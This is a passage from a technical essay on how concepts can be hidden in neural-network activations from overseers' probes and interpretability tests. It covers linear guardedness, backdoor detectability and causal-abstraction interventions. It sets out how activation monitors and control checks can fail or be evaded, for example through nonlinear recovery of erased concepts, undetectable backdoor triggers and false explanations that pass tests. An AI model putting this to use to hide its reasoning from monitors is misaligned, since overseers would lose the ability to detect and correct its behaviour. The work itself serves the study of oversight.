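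The proof in the other direction uses log loss. Suppose the best linear predictor is a constant, so its weights are all zero. Moving any weight slightly away from zero then cannot reduce the loss, so the loss has zero slope in every weight. This slope is a multiple of the difference between the mean of one class and the mean of everything else, so that difference must be zero.

An overseer can therefore compare a few averages instead of testing infinitely many probes. In the earlier example of a bit stored as the product of two signs, both classes have their mean at the origin, so the bit is linearly guarded. But the theorem covers only convex losses, which do not include accuracy, so a straight line can still classify three of the four points correctly.

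### What a later layer can recover

Guardedness describes a single representation, but a network performs further computation on that representation. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether something computed from a guarded representation can still reveal the concept. For example, someone might erase gender from a set of vectors, train a classifier on them to distinguish positive from negative reviews, and find that its predictions reveal the writer's gender.

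For Shannon information, the data processing inequality rules this out, and its proof shows why V-information behaves differently. Take any predictor $f$ that works on the processed data $t(X)$. Applying $t$ and then $f$ gives a predictor that works on $X$ directly and does equally well. If the class contains every predictor, it contains this combination, so $X$ must be at least as useful as $t(X)$. A restricted class may not contain it. A linear probe placed after an MLP block, for instance, is not a linear function of what went into the block. The inequality therefore survives under a condition:

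$$\text{if } f \circ t \in \mathcal{V} \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{V}, \text{ then } I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Z) \le I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z)$$

Researchers disagree only about how to describe the failure. Xu and colleagues write that usable information invalidates the inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also treats decryption as a violation. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

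The two theorems of Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the condition. One concerns a classifier with two possible verdicts. The monitors in this theorem are *discretised*, meaning that each divides the space with a straight line and returns a fixed probability $\delta$ on one side and $1-\delta$ on the other. The classifier also divides the space with a straight line, and outputs only the side on which a point falls. A discretised monitor given this verdict can only repeat, reverse or ignore it, and a discretised monitor given the original vector could do the same. The condition holds, so if the vector $\varepsilon$-guards the concept, the verdict does too.

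The theorem's restriction to discretised monitors is important. Ordinary logistic regression predicts the product of two signs no better than guessing, yet a yes-or-no classifier that picks out one corner of the square leaks this bit, because a "yes" determines it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bit was never guarded against discretised monitors. A discretised monitor with $\delta = 0.75$ has an average loss of 0.81 bits on the square, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

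The other theorem shows that a classifier with more than two labels can undo the guarding. Such a classifier computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. The scores are linear functions of the vector, so they cannot reveal a linearly guarded concept to a linear monitor, but choosing the highest is not a linear operation. Suppose the data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, and the concept alternates from each quadrant to the next. Give the four labels the weights

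$$\alpha(1,1), \quad \alpha(-1,1), \quad \alpha(-1,-1), \quad \alpha(1,-1)$$

with $\alpha > 0$. The highest score then identifies the quadrant, and a log-linear model that reads the label can look up the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this more generally for data that lines divide into $K$ regions, with a single value of the concept in each. However well the representation guards the concept against log-linear models, some $K$-label log-linear classifier produces labels with V-information arbitrarily close to the full 1 bit.

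They tested the idea on short biographies. They represented each biography by a vector from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and erased gender until log-linear models predicted it at most 2% better than always guessing the majority. They then trained a classifier to give each vector one of several labels, together with a second model that predicted gender from the label. With 4 to 8 labels, the pair recovered gender perfectly, but these labels existed only to reveal gender. With two labels, classifiers trained for the ordinary task of telling two professions apart leaked much less about gender than classifiers trained to leak it. The result shows that a later step can recover erased gender, but it doesn't imply that ordinary training will recover it.

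Language models end with this kind of step, a linear score for each token in the vocabulary followed by a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. The theorem of Ravfogel and colleagues implies that the next word might still depend on a concept that is linearly guarded in the final activation, although they note that people had argued the final step could not recover a linearly erased concept because the step is linear. Earlier layers also have MLP blocks between them, so a concept that no linear monitor can read at layer 20 may be easy to read at layer 21. Belrose and colleagues accordingly limit their claim that a network cannot use a guarded concept to cases where the class of predictors is expressive enough relative to the network.

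### The largest and smallest classes

If concealment depends on the class of monitors, the two most obvious choices of class both make the question trivial. One is the class of every possible monitor, and the other contains only the monitor that an overseer actually has.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the case for unlimited monitors in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which treats probing as a way to estimate Shannon information. A probe's log loss is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, so it gives a lower limit on the information in the representation. A better probe brings that limit closer to the true value. They conclude that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, although many researchers had recommended simple ones.

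They then show that this makes the question empty. They assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is reasonable because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. If so, some function maps the vectors back to the sentence, and for any grammatical property $T$ and sentence $S$,

$$I(T; S) = I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

The vectors a network computes from a sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations. A monitor with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the prompt and run the rest of the network, so nothing that a layer retains would be hidden from it. The same would normally be true of a network with random weights.

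At this extreme, then, the only way to keep a concept from the monitor is to remove it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, define the ideal result of doing so. A representation $R$ computed from $X$ has *perfect nonlinear guardedness* if it is statistically independent of the concept $Z$ and no other representation independent of $Z$ keeps more information about $X$. They prove that two conditions are sufficient: $R$ is independent of $Z$, and a decoder given both $R$ and $Z$ can rebuild $X$ exactly. In that case,

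$$I(X; R) = H(X \mid Z)$$

which means that $R$ has lost the concept and kept everything else.

The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the content. If the two are entangled, some of the content one wants to keep also reveals the concept one wants to remove. The guarantee also applies to the whole population of inputs, and training on a finite sample may not achieve it. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, Simai and colleagues reduced the accuracy of gender predictions to about 56%, roughly chance, while predictions of profession were still about 74% accurate. With the best earlier method, predictions of profession were 61% accurate at a similar level of erasure.

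Erasing a concept this thoroughly leaves nothing to conceal. If the network's output depended only on the erased activation, it could not depend on the concept. A network that conceals a concept and still uses it must therefore fail this strict test but pass a weaker one.

At the other extreme, the class contains only a single linear probe and constant guesses. The probe computes only the weighted sum $w^\top x$. Any change in the activation that isn't exactly perpendicular to $w$ alters this score, and a large enough alteration causes errors. In the earlier example, adding a constant was enough. Training a model to write better French might "hide" deception in this sense, and almost any change defeats some fixed monitor. An overseer who relies on one probe needs to know when it has stopped working, but if this counts as concealment, so does any measuring instrument's loss of calibration.

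A useful class lies somewhere between these extremes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which class to choose. The most sensible choice is the class of monitors that the overseer could realistically build. A concept in the same activation may then be hidden from an outside auditor with a few hundred labelled examples but not from the company that trained the model. A concept may also stop being hidden because somebody invents a better monitor, even though nothing in the network has changed. We already talk this way about ciphers, which protect a message until someone learns how to break them.

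### Limits on computing power

Linear and nonlinear monitors differ in the form of their calculations. Cryptographers usually limit the amount of calculation instead. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) do this for a problem close to monitoring. A *backdoor* is a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger, and they ask when a defender who sees an input can detect the trigger.

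The models in their analysis are functions that take $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. The defender's game goes as follows:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but the probability that they disagree on a random input must be at most $\varepsilon$.
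4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and must say which.

The defender has a complete description of the function it receives and can draw further inputs with their outputs. The class $\mathcal{F}$ is *$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the attacker does. Christiano and colleagues explain that the attacker is shorthand for a statement about all the permitted choices of distribution and functions, so the result can be used in a theory of concealment that has no sender. The random choice of trigger is essential, because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could begin with an odd function and "repair" it, and the defender could not tell which of the two was the original.

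If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest confidence it can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. It does so by learning from samples what a more normal function would return for the suspicious input, repeating this many times, and raising the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the actual output.

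That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $\delta > 0$ and every positive $\varepsilon < 1/p(n, 1/\delta)$, a strategy running in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$ wins with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove four main results about such defenders:

- If a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class approximately from examples (efficient PAC learnability), the class is efficiently defendable.
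- The converse fails, at least when programs may consult a shared random function. Some classes are efficiently defendable although no fast algorithm can learn them.
- The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.
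- Polynomial-size decision trees are efficiently defendable when inputs are uniformly random, by a defence about as fast as running the tree once.

The result about circuits shows how much the definition depends on computing power. A polynomial-size circuit has a description of polynomial length, so the VC dimension of the class is also polynomial, and a defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. An efficient defender sees the same complete function but, in the worst case, has no useful advantage over a coin toss. Complete access to a network's weights and activations therefore does not guarantee an overseer that any feasible monitor can find what they contain.

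We should be careful about applying this theorem to real networks, because it is about the worst functions in a very broad class and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces them. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable, which may be the more relevant question because a single pass through a network has a limited number of layers.

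The result for decision trees is more encouraging. The defender only checks how deep in the tree the input ends up, and flags the input if the depth is unusual. It needs no samples and doesn't learn the function. This gives some support to the idea behind activation monitoring, that how a system reaches an answer can reveal something that would take a lot of computation to work out from its answers alone.

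### What a complete claim has to name

The statement that an activation hides a concept from linear probes still leaves too much open for anyone to test it. A complete claim has to name at least:

- the functional form of the monitors, such as a weighted sum or a small neural network
- the computing power available to train and run them
- the number of labelled examples, and where they come from
- the layers and token positions that they read
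- the loss or metric that decides whether they have succeeded
- any side information they have besides the activations

The choice of metric can reverse the result. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability only slightly above one half. At 51%, it is right every time but gains only about 0.03 bits over guessing. Unrestricted logistic regression would increase its weights and become more confident, but people who train probes often penalise large weights.

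For this reason Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness by accuracy, requiring that the best predictor in the class gain less than $\varepsilon$ in accuracy over guessing. They prove that if a concept is guarded in this sense and its two values are equally common, the outputs of a linear yes-or-no classifier are nearly independent of the concept. The differences between the two values in the classifier's rates of "yes" and of "no" add up to at most $4\varepsilon$.

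Labelled data matters because an overseer has only a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE, the erasure method Belrose and colleagues built on their theorem, to four vision models' representations of celebrity photographs. It used 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and having high cheekbones, and measured how well monitors could still detect the erased attribute.

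| Monitor | Examples used for testing | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | the data used to fit the erasure | 0.5 |
| Linear probe | new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | new data | 0.863–0.903 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no evidence that the erasure worked, because once the class means are equal, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every example in that data the same score. On new data, the means are only approximately equal, so some linear signal returns. The neural network's result shows that the linear guarantee has little bearing on nonlinear monitors.

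Too little data can also make a representation look less informative than it is. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with simpler ones that don't change with a word's context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech, but the estimates for BERT were lower in six of eleven languages because the researchers had to train their probes on finite datasets.

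A description of the monitors needs to name the layers they read, because a guarantee at one layer implies little about the next. To remove a concept from a whole language model, Belrose and colleagues applied their erasure to each layer in turn. The description also needs to name the token positions, because a monitor that reads only the last token may miss a concept that the next layer will copy there from an earlier one.

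Side information is probably the easiest item to forget. He and colleagues studied it with chest X-rays, where a hospital might share image representations so that others can detect a collapsed lung but would not want them to reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. The two are strongly associated: about 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with about 11% of those without. Let $W$ be the diagnosis, $Z$ the tube and $E$ the representation. The covariance between representation and tube splits into three parts:

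$$\mathrm{Cov}(E,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Here $q$ is the share of images with a collapsed lung. For each diagnosis $w$, $c_w$ is the covariance between the representation and the presence of a tube among images with that diagnosis, $\rho_w$ is the share of those images with a tube, and $\mu_w$ is their mean representation.

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the representation is still linearly useful for the diagnosis, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ differ, and since tubes are more common with one diagnosis, the last term is not zero. The terms $c_0$ and $c_1$ must cancel it, so they cannot both be zero. Therefore, if erasure hides the tube from linear monitors that lack the diagnosis, linear monitors that have the diagnosis can still detect the tube within at least one of the two groups.

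The experiment confirmed this. After erasure, a linear probe fitted and tested on the same data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. An attacker who knew the diagnosis and could use a neural network distinguished patients with a tube from those without, within diagnosis groups, with an AUROC of 0.771. To rule out finite-sample error, He and colleagues also fitted the erasure on the same representations they released, so that the linear guarantee held exactly. Logistic regression with the diagnosis still reached an AUROC of 0.564 in one group and 0.530 in the other. These figures are modest, but logistic regression is a linear monitor, and the erasure was supposed to stop linear monitors.

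Side information can matter even to a monitor with unlimited power. He and colleagues give an example in which $W$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin tosses and the representation records only whether they differ. No monitor can learn anything about $Z$ from the representation alone, but anyone who also knows $W$ can immediately work out $Z$.

Something similar could easily happen in a language model, since later layers can combine an activation with information from other positions in the text. If a monitor that reads one activation at a time doesn't detect a concept, the concept may be absent, or the monitor may lack the other information the network uses to compute it. Giving the monitor the prompt, or activations from more positions, could reveal a concept that even a far more powerful monitor of the single activation would miss.

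## The view that concealment is a wrong account of what the network computes

The steganographic gap and guardedness both depend on how well someone can predict a concept from an activation. A good prediction shows that the activation contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. An overseer usually wants to know why a network behaves as it does. A monitor helps with this only if it supports an explanation, such as that the network writes flawed code whenever a certain internal variable has a certain value. On the causal view, concealment occurs when such an explanation passes the overseer's tests but a different variable causes the behaviour.

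### Information that is present and information that is used

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment that separates the two. It starts with a language model that writes correct English and adds one neuron to a middle layer. Its value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and no later part of the network reads the neuron. The enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input. Yet a linear probe on that layer would recover the subject's gender without error, and if the two genders were equally common, the V-information would be one bit.

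An overseer who relied on this probe might conclude that the neuron influences what the model writes, when it influences nothing. In the opposite mistake, which is more worrying, a network might come to depend on some other variable while the monitor keeps reading an idle one. The monitor's scores would still be accurate about the input but would no longer be relevant to the behaviour.

Researchers test whether a network uses a property by intervening on its activations. Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a property from the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope behind such work, which is that if changing the activations alters the behaviour predictably, the researcher has found how the network "truly" encodes the feature.

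Removing information from an activation shows only whether that information matters. To learn what part of an activation represents, a researcher can replace its value with a false one and see whether the network's output changes to match. For example, the researcher could give the model a sentence about one key, but insert part of the activation from a sentence about several keys. If the model then continues with "are" instead of "is", that part evidently carried grammatical number. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that we often take an internal state to represent something only if it has the right effects as well as the right causes. The idle neuron has the right causes but no effects.

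### One intervention, step by step

The theory of causal abstraction makes this kind of test exact. It compares the network with an algorithm, a small set of variables with rules for computing each one from earlier ones. An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. An *interchange intervention* replaces part of an activation with its value from another input, and the researcher checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

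Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The task is logical AND. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer is "true" only if both are 1. The proposed algorithm copies the inputs into two variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and answers "true" if both equal 1. The network rotates the input by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers,

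$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above 0. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose an overseer guesses that $h_1$ corresponds to $V_1$ and $h_2$ to $V_2$. One test of this guess goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a *base* input, (0, 1). The hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94.
2. Run it on a *source* input, (1, 1). The hidden numbers are 0.60 and 1.28.
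3. Work out what the algorithm predicts. With $V_1$ from the source and $V_2$ from the base, both variables equal 1, so the answer should be "true".
4. Put the source's $h_1$ into the base run, which gives 0.60 and 0.94.
5. Finish the computation: 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".

The network did not do what the algorithm predicted. *Interchange-intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of interventions in which the network does what the algorithm predicts. The pair above is the only one of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs that fails, so the IIA for swapping $V_1$ is about 94%. That score is less impressive for a mistaken guess than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs.

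The mistake was in the map. Rotating the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the overseer swaps the first of these, the base changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true", as predicted. All 16 pairs now succeed. So $V_1$ does exist in this network, as a direction that runs across both neurons. In general, with $\phi$ as the alignment map, the intervention is

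$$h^{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h^{\text{base}}) \text{ with the coordinates for } V \text{ taken from } \phi(h^{\text{source}})\big)$$

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a large network, so Geiger and colleagues learn it. Their method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the interventions produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. They tested it on a small network that takes four objects as input and determines whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. They compared three explanations, all of which give the right answer on every ordinary input. The table shows the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 dimensions for each variable; guessing would score about 0.50.

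| Variables in the explanation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair is equal, and whether the last pair is | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The explanation with both equalities fits best, but only in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached an IIA of just 0.60 for it. When Geiger and colleagues tried to split the variable for the first equality into parts that identify the objects, they got an IIA of only 0.51. The network therefore seems to store whether the objects are equal without storing which objects they are.

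The same check had a different result in a language task. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other had an IIA of 100%. But this variable split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. They conclude that the layer held both words and did not encode the relation between them.

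The earlier example of a bit stored as the product of two signs behaves similarly, since swapping both signs together transfers the bit every time. An interchange intervention can therefore locate a variable that logistic regression cannot predict, but it may not distinguish the variable from the values used to compute it.

### A candidate definition

These parts can be combined into a definition of concealment, although the following one doesn't come from any paper. Suppose the overseer's tests consist of a class $\Phi$ of alignment maps, a set $D$ of interventions, and a pass mark for IIA, such as 99%. Interventions that change nothing also count, so the tests include ordinary outputs. An explanation $A$ conceals a variable $W$ from the overseer if all of these hold:

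1. $A$ passes on $D$ with some map in $\Phi$.
2. On a wider set of interventions, $A$ fails with every map in $\Phi$.
3. Another explanation $B$, which includes $W$ where $A$ does not, passes on the wider set with a map in $\Phi$.

The last two conditions give meaning to the phrase "a different variable drives the behaviour". Without the second, BERT would count as concealing the identities of the words from anyone who explained its behaviour by the relation between them. That would be odd, because both explanations predict the behaviour well and one is just more detailed.

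An experiment by Sutter and colleagues comes close to a real case, because they knew which explanation was true. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ record whether the objects in each of three pairs match. The expressions

$$(p \land q) \lor (q \land r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q \land (p \lor r)$$

always have the same value, where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". Two algorithms that compute them in these two ways therefore agree on every input, and no test of ordinary outputs can tell them apart. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm internally and another to use the second. With linear maps, the true algorithm had a perfect IIA in both networks. The false one had about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. An overseer who checked only outputs could have accepted the false explanation, and interchange interventions would have exposed it.

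Under the candidate definition, concealment occurs only when the overseer has a false explanation of what the network computes and that explanation passes the overseer's tests. Guardedness treats this case the same as one where the overseer's monitors find nothing and the overseer is merely ignorant. Under the candidate definition, a concept that the network has not finished computing is not concealed just because a linear probe misses it. The definition also does not require a Receiver and a Sentinel of equal ability.

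However, the definition requires more than most monitors provide. A probe for deception returns a score. The usually unstated explanation behind that score is that the network has a variable for deception, the probe reads this variable, and the behaviour depends on it. An overseer would have to write this explanation down as an algorithm before testing it. The definition also requires that a better explanation exist, but not that anyone has found it, so an overseer can show that an explanation has failed without being able to say what was concealed.

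### With unrestricted maps, every explanation passes

Philosophers faced a version of the main difficulty decades ago. In the 1960s, Putnam and others suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's states and preserves the steps between them. Critics replied that such mappings are far too easy to find. In the 1990s, Chalmers answered by requiring that the system have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard develop that answer with causal abstraction, which leaves open which mappings should be allowed.

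Their example of two circuits shows how much depends on this choice. Each circuit takes four bits and determines whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The first circuit computes $B_1$, whether the first two match, and $B_2$, whether the last two match, and then checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. The second computes $D_1$, whether the first two match, but it computes its output, $D_2$, directly from all four bits, so $D_1$ is unused, like the gender neuron.

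Write +1 for yes and −1 for no, so that checking for agreement becomes multiplication and the final answer is $B_1B_2$. Now apply the map

$$(D_1, D_2) \mapsto (D_1,\; D_1 D_2)$$

The second coordinate is $B_1 \cdot B_1B_2 = B_2$, and in these coordinates the second circuit looks exactly like the first. When an overseer swaps in a new $B_1$ and holds $B_2$ fixed, translating back changes $D_2$ along with $D_1$. The output then always matches what the first circuit would produce, so a variable that did nothing appears to be a cause.

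A linear map could not do this, because the amount it adds to $D_2$ depends only on the difference between source and base. For the same difference, the swap sometimes has to raise $D_2$ from −1 to +1 and sometimes lower it from +1 to −1.

Sutter and colleagues prove the general result. Given a task, any algorithm that solves it and any neural network, there is an invertible alignment map under which the network passes every interchange intervention for that algorithm, provided that:

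- there are countably many possible inputs, as there are with text
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer
- the network itself solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation is produced by only one input. An unrestricted map can therefore determine the input from the activation, put the values of the algorithm's variables into separate coordinates, and keep everything else in the remaining coordinates. A swap usually creates a combination of values that no real input produces. The inverse map can be defined to send this combination to any activation, including one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map computes the algorithm's result,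 and the network only converts that result into an output.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely produces different activations for different inputs. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because a network with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some words first, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

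The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. To find out whether one can be learned, they used a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should output Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The four models tested had 31 million to 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of open language models.

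Only the two larger models learned the task. With the nonlinear map, however, the IIA was 100% for all four models before training, when their weights were random. The theorem does not cover these cases, since it assumes that the network solves the task. In practice, then, the problem extends beyond what the theorem proves, and an overseer could find an explanation with perfect IIA for a network that hasn't learned anything.

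Nonlinear maps also removed distinctions that the linear maps had found. In the two networks trained on logically equivalent algorithms, the false explanation scored as well as the true one, or very nearly. In the task with two pairs of objects, the differences between layers disappeared for both explanations based on equality. The explanation based on the first object's identity stayed at about 50%. The nonlinear map could fit this explanation to 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99%, but not to the full 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues infer that the full set required a more complex map than the one they used, which would make the result consistent with the theorem.

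If $\Phi$ contains every invertible map, the tests reject only explanations that get some ordinary output wrong. The second condition of the candidate definition can therefore hold only for those explanations, and nothing else counts as concealed. An overseer could discover such an error by comparing outputs, without looking inside the network.

### Passing for the wrong reasons

Restricting the maps removes this problem but leaves others. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. So when one explanation passes the tests, others may pass too. If two explanations pass every further test and each omits a variable that the other includes, the candidate definition counts neither variable as concealed. It gives a clear answer only when wider tests rule out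 one of the explanations.

Another dispute is about whether an intervention can create the effect it seems to reveal. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. Two sentences with singular subjects, one about a man and one about a woman, could then have the activations (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

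Replacing the man's gender coordinate with the woman's has no effect on the verb. Replacing the number coordinate has no effect either, because both sentences have the same value there. But suppose the overseer swaps the component along the diagonal between the two axes. The activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the man's activation gives (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. It now looks as if the model makes verbs plural for women, although it doesn't do this on ordinary text.

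Makelov and colleagues described such "interpretability illusions" in 2024. In their version, the coordinate that affects the output is dormant on normal inputs, and the coordinate that distinguishes the inputs lies in the null space, the set of directions in which changes don't affect the output. They argued that an explanation that relies on the null space is unfaithful to the network.

Wu and colleagues replied that this criterion rules out valid interventions. A genuine representation from an earlier layer may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore (the null space), so a good intervention on it can also move the activation along those directions. The reply seems right about the criterion, but it doesn't show that the illusions are harmless, because an overseer still needs a way to tell a genuine variable from two unrelated directions that a map has combined.

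*Parasite Features* proposes causal independence as the test. It calls an explanation parasitic if it links a direction that separates the inputs with a direction that steers the output, when the two are causally independent in the network's own computation. Neither direction has to lie in the null space. Causal independence is hard to define here, and the paper gives only conditions that should be sufficient for it, such as the two concepts being unrelated in the training data.

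Its main theorem is that an invertible linear map can always produce such an explanation if the two directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along the first direction relative to their spread. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. The two-coordinate example shows why rotations are safer. A rotation that swaps a single chosen direction can move at most half of the gender difference into the number coordinate. A general linear map can also amplify the difference, so it can push the activation as far as needed.

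The paper tests this on arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for whether to carry a one. Earlier researchers looked for this variable with rotations and failed. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates succeeded, in that swapping the supposed variable changed the tens digit as predicted.

But when the researchers deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two dimensions at random left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the variable thought to do its carrying, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Within the two dimensions, one direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and a direction at right angles to it raised or lowered the answer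 by ten. In a comparison with real agreement between subject and verb, a single direction could both separate the cases and change the output. The researchers could also make the carry direction change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes little sense if it is part of how the model adds.

This is the closest these experiments came to finding concealment in the causal sense in a pretrained language model. The explanation was plausible and passed the standard test, but the model apparently computed the sums in some other way. The case won't fully meet the candidate definition until someone finds the true explanation.

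### Which maps to allow

The causal definition therefore needs a restricted class of maps, just as guardedness needs a class of monitors. There are three main proposals for how to restrict the maps.

The first is linearity. Linear maps identified the true algorithm in the two networks whose algorithms were known. In the Pythia experiment, their IIA also followed the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy quite closely during training, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some things nonlinearly, such as the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and a linear test may reject a true explanation that involves them. They also say they cannot formally explain why the linear results seem more believable. In some cases the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, so even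 a linear map may partly learn the task itself. The carrying experiment also shows that a false explanation can pass when the map is only slightly more general than a rotation.

A complexity penalty avoids a sharp cutoff. An overseer would record how complex a map must be for an explanation to pass, and prefer explanations that pass with simple maps. The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. Late in training, nonlinear maps with only one or two layers reached perfect IIA, which suggests the relevant variable had become easier to isolate. It is hard to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in IIA justifies. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and note that researchers had the same argument about probes for years without settling it.

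A partial remedy is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues did this with rotations. In small random networks the IIA stayed at chance, and it rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. If a class of maps scores 100% on random weights, an overseer learns nothing from a 100% score on a trained model. This comparison rules out classes that are clearly too powerful, but it doesn't settle how to weigh complexity against accuracy.

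Generalisation is the most promising restriction. In the mango experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still had perfect IIA and the linear map had fairly high IIA. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which testing on new sentences alone had not done. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that questions about implementation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This restriction also suits an overseer, who mainly needs explanations for untested situations.

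Testing an explanation on new inputs isn't enough alone. In the logic experiment, the nonlinear maps fitted the false algorithm even on fresh test inputs, and the carrying variable passed on held-out sums. Anyone who claims that an explanation generalises must say how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The most defensible test at present would use simple maps and inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit the maps, and would compare the result with the result from an untrained network. An overseer who finds a suspicious variable could also delete it, as in the carrying experiment, to see whether the network needs it.

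Given enough data, allowing more powerful monitors can only make it easier for an overseer to detect a concept, but allowing more powerful maps lets more explanations pass, including false ones.

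## The view that concealment needs an aim

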